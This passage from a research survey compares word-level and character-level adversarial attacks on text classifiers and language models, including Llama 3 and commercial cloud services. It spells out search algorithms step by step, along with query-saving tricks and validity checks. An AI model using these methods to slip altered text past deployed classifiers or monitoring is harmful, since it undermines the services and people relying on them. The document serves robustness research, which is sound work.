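A greedy search never goes back to a word it has already replaced, so it can miss swaps that work well only together. Alzantot and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps many altered texts at once and combines them:

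1. Make 60 altered copies of the text. In each, choose a word at random and replace it with whichever candidate most raises the score for the wrong label.
2. Query the victim model on every copy, and stop if the best one fools it.
3. Carry the best copy over unchanged. To make each of the others, draw two parents, favouring those with high scores, and take each word at random from one parent or the other.
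4. Make one more swap in each new text, then return to step 2, for at most 20 rounds.

Applying the swaps one after another to a single version of each review fooled the model 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words, while the genetic search succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7%.

Particle swarm optimisation, the search method that Zang and colleagues chose, also keeps 60 texts. It records the best version of each text so far and the best version overall. In every round, it may copy into a text some words from that text's own best version, and then some from the overall best. Early rounds draw more on each text's own best version, which keeps the texts varied, and later rounds draw more on the overall best, which makes them more alike. The search also swaps words at random to try new combinations, and these swaps become less likely as a text moves further from the original.

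Zang and colleagues tested the source of candidate words and the search method separately, and found that both made a large difference. Against BERT on SST-2, a greedy search succeeded 56.2% of the time with candidates from word vectors, 64.6% with WordNet and 74.8% with sememes. Replacing the greedy search with a swarm search raised the sememe result to 91.2%.

### The results and the human checks

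These are the headline results on IMDB film reviews:

| Attack | Victim model | Attack success rate | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | LSTM | 97% | 14.7% | 2,257 |
| TextFooler | BERT | 85% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Sememes with particle swarm | BERT | 98.7% | 3.7% | 5,375 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 87% | 4.4% | 454 |

The success rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are calculated from the reported accuracies, which fell from 90.9% to 13.6% and 11.4% respectively. The query counts for the genetic and swarm attacks come from *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, which reran both and found success rates of about 95%. The genetic and swarm experiments also limited reviews to 100 words, while reviews in the other two averaged 215, so the table doesn't rank the attacks exactly. All the rates are for victim models from 2020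 or earlier.

Shorter texts need proportionally more changes. To attack BERT, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in MR sentences and 22.0% in AG News items. The difficulty also depends on the label. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a model classify a real news article as fake, but much harder to make it classify a fake one as real.

Each team also asked people to judge its examples. The most favourable result is from Alzantot and colleagues, whose twenty volunteers gave 100 altered reviews their original labels 92.3% of the time. In one review, "terrible acting, terrible plot" had become "horrific acting, horrific plot", and the model classified the altered review as positive. The volunteers also rated how far each altered review differed from its original, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, not far from the midpoint of 2.5, though the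 researchers call the difference small.

Judges gave TextFooler's altered sentences the same label as the originals in 92% of cases on MR, where the attack targeted an LSTM, and in 85% on SNLI, where it targeted BERT. (The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.) Grammar ratings on MR fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. Even so, the errors that Jin and colleagues print are bad, such as "One man testify the ransom money to the other", where the original had "shows".

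The other two evaluations give more reason for doubt. Li and colleagues had three people label each text and took the majority answer. Human accuracy fell from 91% on original IMDB reviews to 85% on altered ones, and from 90% to 70% on MNLI, a more varied collection of the same kind as SNLI. Li and colleagues suggest that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, so changing one sentence makes the connection harder to see. If so, the original label is no longer clearly correct. Zang and colleagues found that people gave the original label to 72.0% of the SST-2 sentences altered to fool BERT, compared with 90.0% of the unaltered ones. People rated the altered sentences almost as natural, at 2.18 against 2.30 on a three-point scale.

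### Why these rates are so far above 2%

The type of model explains little of the difference from HotFlip's 2% success rate. Jin and colleagues also attacked a word-level convolutional network on film-review sentences from the MR dataset, and its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 2.8%, a success rate of about 96%.

TextFooler could make more swaps. It changed 14.3% of the words in those sentences, or about three in a sentence of average length, and roughly 13 words in an average IMDB review when attacking BERT. But extra swaps can't be the whole explanation either, because the swarm attack succeeded against BERT on SST-2 91.2% of the time with few swaps. When it succeeded, it changed only 8.2% of the words, typically one or two in sentences that average 17 words, which is about as many as HotFlip allowed.

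The candidate sets probably explain most of the remaining difference. HotFlip's filters may have left many words with no replacement, while Zang and colleagues, using sememes, had about eleven for each word. TextFooler's similarity threshold of 0.7 and HotFlip's of 0.8 aren't directly comparable because the two attacks use different word vectors. The later attacks also run the model on the candidates, while HotFlip relies on gradient estimates that may miss a good swap.

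Looser thresholds raise the success rate, but some of the gain is illusory. Zang and colleagues relaxed the rules of the genetic attack and measured both success and the share of examples that kept their label for human readers. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of the rate of label-preserving success on SST-2:

| Victim model | Rules | Attack success rate | Kept the label | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
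| BiLSTM | original | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| BiLSTM | relaxed | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |
| BERT | original | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT | relaxed | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |

Against the BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, relaxing the rules produced more label-preserving successes and more invalid ones. Against BERT, it raised the headline success rate by 17 points but left the rate of label-preserving successes about the same.

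The same calculation still supports the case for word-level attacks. For sememes with particle swarm against BERT, it gives $0.912 \times 0.720$, or about 66%. Text that keeps its label can still have awkward grammar or a changed meaning, but even a large further deduction for these problems would leave the figure far above 2%.

### Cutting the number of queries

Thousands of queries per text might be too many for an attacker who faces a rate limit or a monitoring system. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* therefore replaces the search step with a local search. At each step, it considers every way to add, undo or replace one word swap, and makes the best change. With sememe candidates against BERT on SST-2, the local search took 344 queries per sentence and the swarm search took 1,642, and both succeeded about 89% of the time.

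Local search finds more successful attacks than greedy search but needs more queries. When both used TextFooler's candidate substitutions against BERT on MR, local search succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for greedy search, but averaged 614 queries instead of 128.

More recent work tries to reduce the number of queries greedy attacks need without lowering their success rate. Ranking the words in a 215-word review by deleting each in turn takes 215 queries before the attack has tried a single replacement. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) first delete whole sentences to find the most influential one, then test only the words inside it. If the review has ten sentences of about 21 words, this method takes about 31 queries to find the first word to replace. The actual saving is smaller, since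 the attack usually has to find several words and then test replacements for each.

Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the method needed an average of 362 queries on IMDB, about 15% fewer than the 425 for ordinary greedy search, and its success rate was 98% instead of 99%. Belde and colleagues advertise savings of up to 25.82%, but their example compares the 362 queries with 484 for an earlier method that repeatedly splits the text in half. Against GPT-2, the method reduced the average by more, from 593 queries to 428, and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%.

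Against Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, the new search variants saved almost no queries. The greedy search needed 430 queries and the best variant 415, and most of the other variants needed more than the greedy search. But the greedy attack, using WordNet synonyms, still fooled Llama 3 on 98% of the IMDB reviews while changing 7% of the words. Word swaps evidently fool more than just older and smaller classifiers. The greedy attack did worse on AG News, where it succeeded between 67% and 78% of the time, depending on the model, and changed more than a quarter of the words. Belde and colleagues did not ask people to check any of the examples.

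An attacker can save more by doing nearly all of the search on other models. The difficulty is that a text which fools one model often fails on the next. Jin and colleagues found that LSTM and convolutional classifiers still labelled about 85% of the IMDB examples made for BERT correctly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, address this by attacking a group of substitute models together. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, they compute

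$$\delta(x) = \sum_n w_n \left( M_n(x, y) - \max_{y' \neq y} M_n(x, y') \right),$$

where $M_n(x, y)$ is the score that substitute model $n$ gives to label $y$, and $w_n$ is the weight of that model. A low $\delta$ means that the group as a whole is close to a wrong answer, or already there. They repeat the search with several deliberately different sets of weights, so that the resulting texts don't all exploit the same weakness. Each search first makes more swaps than the limit allows and then restores the original words that matter least. Only a few of the most promising texts go to the victim model. Liu and colleagues report higher success than competing methods at the lowest query cost, in tests that included commercial services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud.

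Some services return only a label, without the scores that TextFooler and the genetic search need. An attacker can instead start with a heavily altered text that the model already misclassifies, and restore the original words one at a time as long as the label stays wrong. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, observe that the many label-only attacks now available succeed on different texts. They take seven such attacks and look for a sequence of three that work well together, out of $7 \times 6 \times 5 = 210$ possible sequences. They choose one using 100 development examples and a BERT model, then reuse it on other datasets and models, including the large language model Qwen2.5. When one attack in the sequence fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining query budget.

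Chen and colleagues report that the chosen sequence of attacks consistently beats each attack used alone. A weaker attack can improve the sequence by succeeding on texts where the stronger ones fail.

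## How many word-level attacks survive checks of meaning and grammar

HotFlip's success rate of 2% and the later rates above 90% need not contradict each other. A third view is that the difficulty comes from the constraints researchers impose, so word-level attacks get harder as the definition of an acceptable swap gets stricter. The strongest evidence for this comes from Morris and colleagues, who kept TextFooler's search but tightened its rules until people broadly agreed that the altered texts preserved the original meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset they tried.

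### TextFooler under stricter rules

Morris and colleagues first checked two attacks as published, TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Ten crowd workers judged each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset. They rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' pass mark of 4. Earlier evaluations had often asked how similar the two texts were, which is an easier test to pass because people may call two texts similar merely for sharing most of their words.

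The attacks did no better on grammar. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as a verb in the wrong form after "to" ("want to knew"), which appeared 123 times in 3,115 altered texts and twice in the originals. Crowd workers shown a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences marked 57% of TextFooler's sentences as computer-altered, compared with 18.6% of the originals.

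The stricter version of the attack, TFAdjusted, differs from TextFooler in three rules:

- Words. The vectors of the old and new word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. (TextFooler's own threshold is 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues and 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues.) The researchers chose 0.9 after showing people pairs of words and asking whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence.
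- Sentences. The vectors of the old and new text must have a similarity of at least 0.98. The researchers generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and at 0.98 the judges agreed on average that the meaning had survived.
- Grammar. LanguageTool must not detect a new error.

These are the results against BERT, with the meaning ratings where people gave them:

| Dataset | Success, original rules | Success, strict rules | Meaning, original rules | Meaning, strict rules |
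|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers telling real sentences from altered ones were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's output and 58.8% of the time with the strict version's. Guessing would give 50%.

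The researchers printed ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler fooled the model on nine of the ten sentences, and the strict version on one. Most of the eight lost examples were invalid. In one, "hardly memorable" had become "just memorable", and in another, a "powerful" story had become a "pompous" one. In the sentence where both versions succeeded, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the strict version chose a better substitute, "clever traits". But the strict rules also excluded a change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which few readers would object to. Because the rules exclude some valid examples, 10.6% may be too low as an estimate of how often a valid one exists.

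### Which rule does the work

Morris and colleagues ran the strict attack again with one rule removed at a time, which helps to separate the difficulty of preserving meaning from that of preserving grammar:

| Rules in force | Yelp | IMDB | MR | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| No grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| No sentence rule | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
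| No word rule | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

Dropping the grammar check raises the attack's success rate by about one percentage point. Dropping the word-similarity rule restores most of the lost success, and on IMDB it raises the rate slightly above TextFooler's original 85.0%. This is possible because TextFooler also has a word-similarity threshold, though a lower one, so an attack with no threshold is looser in that respect.

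Grammar is a real obstacle, but a strict rule about meaning mostly covers it. The grammar check acts only on swaps that the other two rules have already let through, and a swap that breaks the grammar will often fail one of those rules too, so nearly all the difficulty appears to lie in meaning. On its own, the check would matter much more. TextFooler introduced new grammar errors in 52.8% of its IMDB examples and 28.3% of its MR examples. Discarding those examples would cut its success rate from 85.0% to about 40% on IMDB and from 86.6% to about 62% on MR, though the true loss would be smaller because the attack could often find a grammatical swap instead.

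A more thorough search doesn't help much either. Under the strict rules on MR, a genetic search that used over 160 times as many queries as the greedy search raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%. If the greedy search had overlooked many acceptable fooling texts, the genetic search should have found many more. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. TextFooler owed that advantage to looser rules, since its search is the weaker of the two when the rules are equal.

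The greedy search averaged 27 queries per sentence. MR sentences have about 20 words, so ranking the words takes most of those queries and leaves only about six for trying replacements. With so few permitted swaps, many of the failures are probably weak evidence about the model. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That is fair as a statement about the attacks, but trying about six replacements per sentence is not a hard test of a model.

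### What the filters miss

The strict rules may not separate valid swaps from invalid ones reliably enough to give a good estimate. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found serious faults in both the sets of candidate swaps and the filters meant to remove invalid swaps.

Chiang and Lee started with PWWS, an attack that takes its candidate replacements from WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, and PWWS pools the lists. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" would fit. But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, so the candidates also include "urge". Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 texts that PWWS had used to fool a BERT news classifier, with 26,600 replaced words in total. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the sense the sentence called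 for. Another 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as "recommendation" for "recommend".

Other sources of candidates fared worse. For words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, they drew up lists of 30 candidates in three ways and counted what was in them:

| Source of the 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Other words |
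|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

These counts understate how many substitutes a reader would accept. An automatic tool decided which sense each word had, and its mistakes can cause a good synonym to be counted as a bad one. WordNet also draws fine distinctions between senses, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense may still be acceptable, and a word can suit a sentence without being in WordNet's list. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the words in the last column, but they print samples and consider most of them unrelated. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, most of the words in the lists would be ones an attack ought to reject.

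The word-similarity rule is poor at rejecting wrong-sense synonyms and other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee tested how well it tells right-sense synonyms from other substitutions, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The rule scored 0.980 against antonyms but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing, because "recommends" lies closer to "recommend" than "commend" does. Raising the threshold, as Morris and colleagues did, therefore favours changes of tense and number over real synonyms.

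Sentence similarity has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high when the meaning changes. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the similarity to the original text fell by about as much as when they used synonyms. Even after they swapped ten words for random common ones, it stayed around 0.80, and the minimum required in attacks is typically 0.85 or lower.

Only the grammar checker is left to catch changes of tense and number, and it misses most of them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool saw no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into a wrong form. LanguageTool detected only 0.97 errors per item. They also read the strict attack's output and found that many of its swaps were broken verbs of this kind. A reader will still understand a sentence with a wrong verb ending, which is why the meaning ratings could rise above 4, but the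 texts are not grammatical. The zero rate of new grammar errors that Morris and colleagues report means only that LanguageTool found none. The strict success rates are therefore unreliable, because they include ungrammatical texts and leave out some good ones like the "presentable date film".

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined people's judgements of individual word swaps with a probabilistic analysis. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed, from four word-level methods, fail to preserve meaning. Requiring every swap to preserve meaning can produce very high failure rates in long texts. If each swap independently had a 75% chance of preserving meaning, a review with 13 swaps would keep its meaning only about 2% of the time, even though most of the swaps would be fine.

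### Whether readers still give the original label

A text can lose some of its meaning and still keep its label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues measured how often altered texts keep their label and tested whether people could find valid swaps that algorithms miss. They asked 43 crowd workers to fool RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, by replacing individual words in IMDB reviews. The workers saw how important each word was to the model and how each change affected its confidence, and had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review.

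With no constraints, the workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews. When they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar, the figure dropped to 49%. The constrained task came last, so practice should have helped with it, which makes the drop more telling. (Academic researchers with experience in the field did worse still.) A separate group of people then rated the sentiment of the results. Here the last column but one multiplies the success rate by the share of successful texts that kept their sentiment:

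| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Product | Texts with more grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with constraints | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 92.4% |
| Sememes with particle swarm | 100% | 82% | 82% | 22.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 56.5% |

BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to suggest replacements. All four algorithms ran with their default settings, so TextFooler used the loose rules that Morris and colleagues criticise.

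The human results support the view that constraints make word-level attacks hard. Even people trying to preserve the meaning often changed the sentiment. But their successful attacks took only about 11 queries on average, compared with 515 for TextFooler, and crowd workers can't be expected to try thousands of versions. So 49% isn't an upper limit.

TextFooler's 93% supports the opposite conclusion. If only the label matters, a loose attack found a valid adversarial example for roughly nine reviews in ten, and most of the successes that the strict rules eliminate would have been valid. The figure overstates the attack's success a little because it leaves out texts whose average rating is exactly in the middle of the scale. One published example helps explain the high figure. A reviewer had called a film "one of the dullest movies", and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses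 the sentence's meaning. The judges still gave the altered review the most negative rating available because the rest of it was scathing. One such swap can determine the label of a single sentence from MR, but a long review has other sentences that convey its sentiment.

Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because TextFooler also did well in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used texts of at most 50 words. The victim models were DistilBERT classifiers for three kinds of review. Each of the 378 participants first saw five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, and gave each a label before saying whether a computer had altered it. The overall rate of 28% disagreement with the original label hides large differences between the nine attacks:

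| Texts | Original label given | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Sememes with particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |

Participants' labels for BAE's texts were little better than chance. For TextFooler and three other attacks, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant. However, the same participants suspected that most of TextFooler's texts had been altered, and rated how well they preserved meaning near the middle of the scale. When participants knew how many words an attack had changed, they could identify about half of those words. TextFooler's texts thus tend to keep their label but fail the constraints on meaning and on not looking altered, which reconciles most of its good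 results with the poor ones that Morris and colleagues report.

People also noticed new grammar errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool detected errors in 17.7%, which fits what Chiang and Lee found about broken verbs. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that people were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors. This surprising result may come from misreading the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant no errors. If the published figures follow that wording, people suspected 73.0% of the texts they thought ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they thought correct, as one would expect.

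A benchmark needs a higher standard than one reader's label. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a test set for language models, had five annotators label each text and kept it only if at least four gave the original label. The average rejection rate was between 86% and 96%, depending on the task, over a mixture of word-level and sentence-level attacks. The rate is high partly because of the voting rule. If each annotator independently gave the original label 72% of the time, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, only 57% of texts would pass. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), which builds a benchmark for Tibetan, is even stricter and requires every annotator to score a text's acceptability at 4 or 5.

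### Substitutions written by language models

A language model that can read the whole sentence might supply the good synonyms that word vectors and WordNet lack. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* tested this in 2023 with LLM-Attack. The attack ranks the words by importance, as TextFooler does. It then gives the sentence and the chosen word to ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese large language model, and prompts it for 15 synonyms that would preserve the sentence's meaning, syntax and grammar. The attack never changes names or pronouns, may alter at most 40% of the words, and must keep the sentence's similarity to the original above 0.9.

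The researchers attacked BERT on 500 texts from each of three datasets, and ran TextFooler and BAE under LLM-Attack's rules for comparison. Two people then judged successful examples:

| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp | Original label given | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, own rules | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% | – | – |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's rules | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
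| BAE, LLM-Attack's rules | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |

LLM-Attack's examples seldom aroused suspicion and were almost as clear as the unaltered texts, 90.2% of which the judges gave the original label. Its success rate is also much higher than the 5% to 15% that Morris and colleagues found, but this is mainly because the filters are looser, since TextFooler succeeds more often than LLM-Attack under the same rules. The language model improves the quality of the examples, not the success rate. Even counting only texts that keep their label, TextFooler succeeds more often on IMDB, at about 60% against 48%.

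The evidence from human evaluators is limited. All the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 92, which suggests that the two evaluators judged only 46 texts per attack. The example they both preferred changes "rewarded with some fine acting" to "advantaged with some fine acting", which keeps the meaning but is hardly idiomatic. Newer language models would probably write better lists than ChatGLM-Pro did, and repeating the experiment with more judges could well give different results.

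Later attacks have tended to relax the guarantee of validity instead of strengthening it. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses as a baseline a method that simply instructs a language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, checks whether the result fools the victim model, and tries up to twenty times. Validity there rests on the model's obedience to the instruction. *LBA* (2026) treats quality as something to maximise:

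$$\max_{x'} \; Q(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x) \ \text{ within } \eta \text{ queries.}$$

Here $f$ gives the victim model's label, $\eta$ is the query budget, and $Q$ rises with the fluency of the altered text and its similarity to the original. This pushes the search towards better texts, but the constraints set no minimum for $Q$, so a bad text that fools the model still satisfies them. The number of valid examples therefore can't be inferred from the attack's success rate.

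The older attacks are still in use and still have the same faults. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) attacks language models that review scientific papers. In one of its sample edits, BERT-Attack changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". This reverses the phrase's meaning, so a human reviewer who reached a different opinion after the change would not be making a mistake.

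### Character-level attacks under the same rule

Researchers seldom hold character-level attacks to these standards, and usually exempt them from the grammar constraint. *TaeBench* (2024), which filters adversarial versions of toxic comments for quality, points out that the large studies of validity by Chiang and Lee and by Dyrmishi and colleagues examine only word substitution. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out character-level attacks because people notice them easily and spelling checkers can undo them.

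If character-level attacks had to produce correctly spelled, grammatical text with the same meaning, almost none of their edits would qualify. None of HotFlip's would, because its vocabulary rule excludes real words. Other attacks could still turn one real word into another, but these edits nearly always change the meaning or break the sentence. In "The recut film is now good", for example, single edits can produce "file", "not" or "food". The attacker could still write "re-cut" with a hyphen, end the review with an exclamation mark or, in other texts, exchange British and American spellings. Out of as many as 1,705 possible edits, only a handful would remain.

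The exemption makes sense in some settings, since typos are normal in chat messages and online reviews, and a spammer may not care about spelling if readers can understand the message. But the same spammer would not mind "want to knew" either. The ablation by Morris and colleagues suggests that exempting word-level attacks from the grammar check too would raise their success rate by only about a percentage point, because they must still pass the checks on meaning. Those checks have no direct equivalent for typos, since "goox" normally has no vector to compare with that of "good". A researcher would have to ask people whether the sentence still means the same, and they would probably say yes for most single typos.

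Only the label test has been applied at both levels. HotFlip's character edits lowered human readers' accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. TextFooler's word swaps lowered it by not much more, about 2.9 points, in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, although the texts and tasks differ. Whichever model is under attack, word-level attacks will tend to seem harder if typos only have to pass the label test while synonyms have to preserve meaning and correct grammar.

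## Search cost and success on the same model

Validity rules limit which texts an attacker may use, but the attacker still has to find one that fools the model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran attacks at both levels against the same models and found that the quality of the search mattered more than the level. On all five datasets, the word-level attack TextFooler did better against BERT than two older character-level attacks but worse than Charmer, a new character-level attack.

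### How many options each search has

Take a text of 100 characters in an alphabet of 60 symbols. By the formula $(|\Gamma|+1)(2|S|+1)$, it has at most $61 \times 201 = 12{,}261$ single-character edits. The number of word swaps depends on the candidate sets:

| What the attacker may change | Texts one change away | Texts with several changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any character, up to ten edits | at most 12,261 | between about $6 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{41}$ |
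| Twelve words with ten candidates each | 120 | $11^{12} - 1$, or about $3 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Four words with one candidate each | 4 | $2^4 - 1 = 15$ |

Strict rules on meaning might leave only 15 texts, as in the last row. An attacker can query all of them in a moment, and if none fools the model, a better search would not have helped. This fits the finding that a far more thorough search added little to TextFooler's success under strict rules.

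Unlike strict word-level search, character-level search will hardly ever run out of edits, but scoring them all takes a lot of computation. Trying 12,261 single edits is slow but possible, and allowing a second edit raises the maximum to about 150 million texts. Character-level search therefore needs a good way to choose which edits to try.

More options also give the attacker more chances to succeed. Suppose each altered text independently had a 1% chance of fooling the model. The attacker would then succeed 14% of the time with 15 texts, 70% of the time with 120, and practically always with 12,261. Real edits aren't independent, since most ways of changing the second letter of "good" probably affect the model similarly. But even if a hundred character edits counted as only one independent try, they would give the attacker about as many tries as the 120 word swaps.

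### Two attacks that guess at typos

DeepWordBug, a character-level attack from 2018, ranks words by their effect on the model and then misspells the important ones. *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* (Formento, Foo and colleagues, 2023) describes the four misspellings DeepWordBug tries for each word: inserting a random letter, deleting a letter, replacing one, or swapping two neighbours. It needs only about 36 queries per sentence against BERT on MR because it tries so few of the possible edits, which number up to 549 for a single edit to a four-letter word in a 60-symbol alphabet.

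TextBugger tries a somewhat larger sample of typos and keeps the best. It can also replace whole words, so it is a mixed attack, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues count it as character-level. In one of their sample texts, it changes "talks" to "conversation" and "Unions" to "Associations". It also inserts unusual characters that BERT's tokenizer doesn't recognise, so the tokenizer substitutes a placeholder for unknown text. Between 17% and 50% of its altered texts contained such a placeholder, depending on the dataset.

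Neither attack updates its ranking of the words after making an edit, even though one edit can change which word matters most next.

### How Charmer chooses an edit

Charmer is a black-box attack that needs the model's scores. It measures how close an altered text $S'$ is to fooling the model by

$$\mathcal{L}(S') = \max_{y' \neq y} f(S')_{y'} - f(S')_{y},$$

where $f(S')_{y}$ is the model's score for the correct label $y$. This is the score of the best wrong label minus that of the correct one, so a value above zero means that the attack has succeeded. The search then goes as follows:

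1. List every slot in the text where an edit could go.
2. Put a space in each slot in turn and query the model. (If the slot already holds a space, delete it instead.) Keep the 20 slots that give the highest values of $\mathcal{L}$.
3. In each of those slots, try every symbol in the alphabet, and also try leaving the slot empty. Keep the single altered text with the highest value.
4. Stop if the model now gives a wrong label. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the altered text, up to a limit of ten edits, or 20 for the longer items in AG News.

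For a 100-character text, one round takes $201 + 20 \times 61 = 1{,}421$ queries, compared with 12,261 for trying every character in every slot. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only the best slot and needs 262 queries.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 slots after testing values from 1 to 70 on SST-2, with one edit allowed per sentence. The success rate rose steadily up to about 20 slots and only slowly after that. Picking the same number of slots at random worked much less well, so the test with spaces is a useful guide. They also tried every slot, which gives the highest success rate any single edit could achieve. Researchers can rarely compute robust accuracy directly, but they can here because the permitted set is small enough to search in full. With one edit, Charmer fooled an ordinarily trained BERT on 64% of the sentences the model had classified correctly.

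Unlike HotFlip, Charmer has no rule against producing real words, so it would probably produce an invalid text from "The recut film is now good". Replacing the "w" with a space gives "no good", so Charmer would rank that position near the top. It would then try a "t" there, producing "not good", and count the result as a success.

### Charmer and TextFooler against BERT

These are the results for AG News and SST-2. Edit distance counts characters for both word-level and character-level attacks, and similarity is the cosine similarity between the two texts' sentence-encoder embeddings.

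| Dataset | Attack | Success | Edit distance | Similarity | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 11.8 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| AG News | TextBugger | 50.9% | 19.8 | 0.90 | 1.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 79.0% | 53.2 | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| AG News | Charmer | 98.5% | 3.7 | 0.95 | 8.7 |
| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| SST-2 | TextBugger | 68.5% | 6.0 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
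| SST-2 | TextFooler | 95.2% | 17.2 | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| SST-2 | Charmer | 100.0% | 1.5 | 0.90 | 1.3 |

On the same model and texts, word-level attacks look easier when only DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler are compared, but character-level attacks look easier once Charmer is added. The order is the same on the other three datasets, with Charmer at 97% or above and TextFooler between 80% and 92%.

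A typo attack older than Charmer also beat TextFooler on AG News in the same tests. This 2019 attack by Pruthi and colleagues, which looks for the best character to change without first narrowing down the positions, succeeded on 90% of items. But it took 49 seconds per item, and it succeeded only 18% of the time on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

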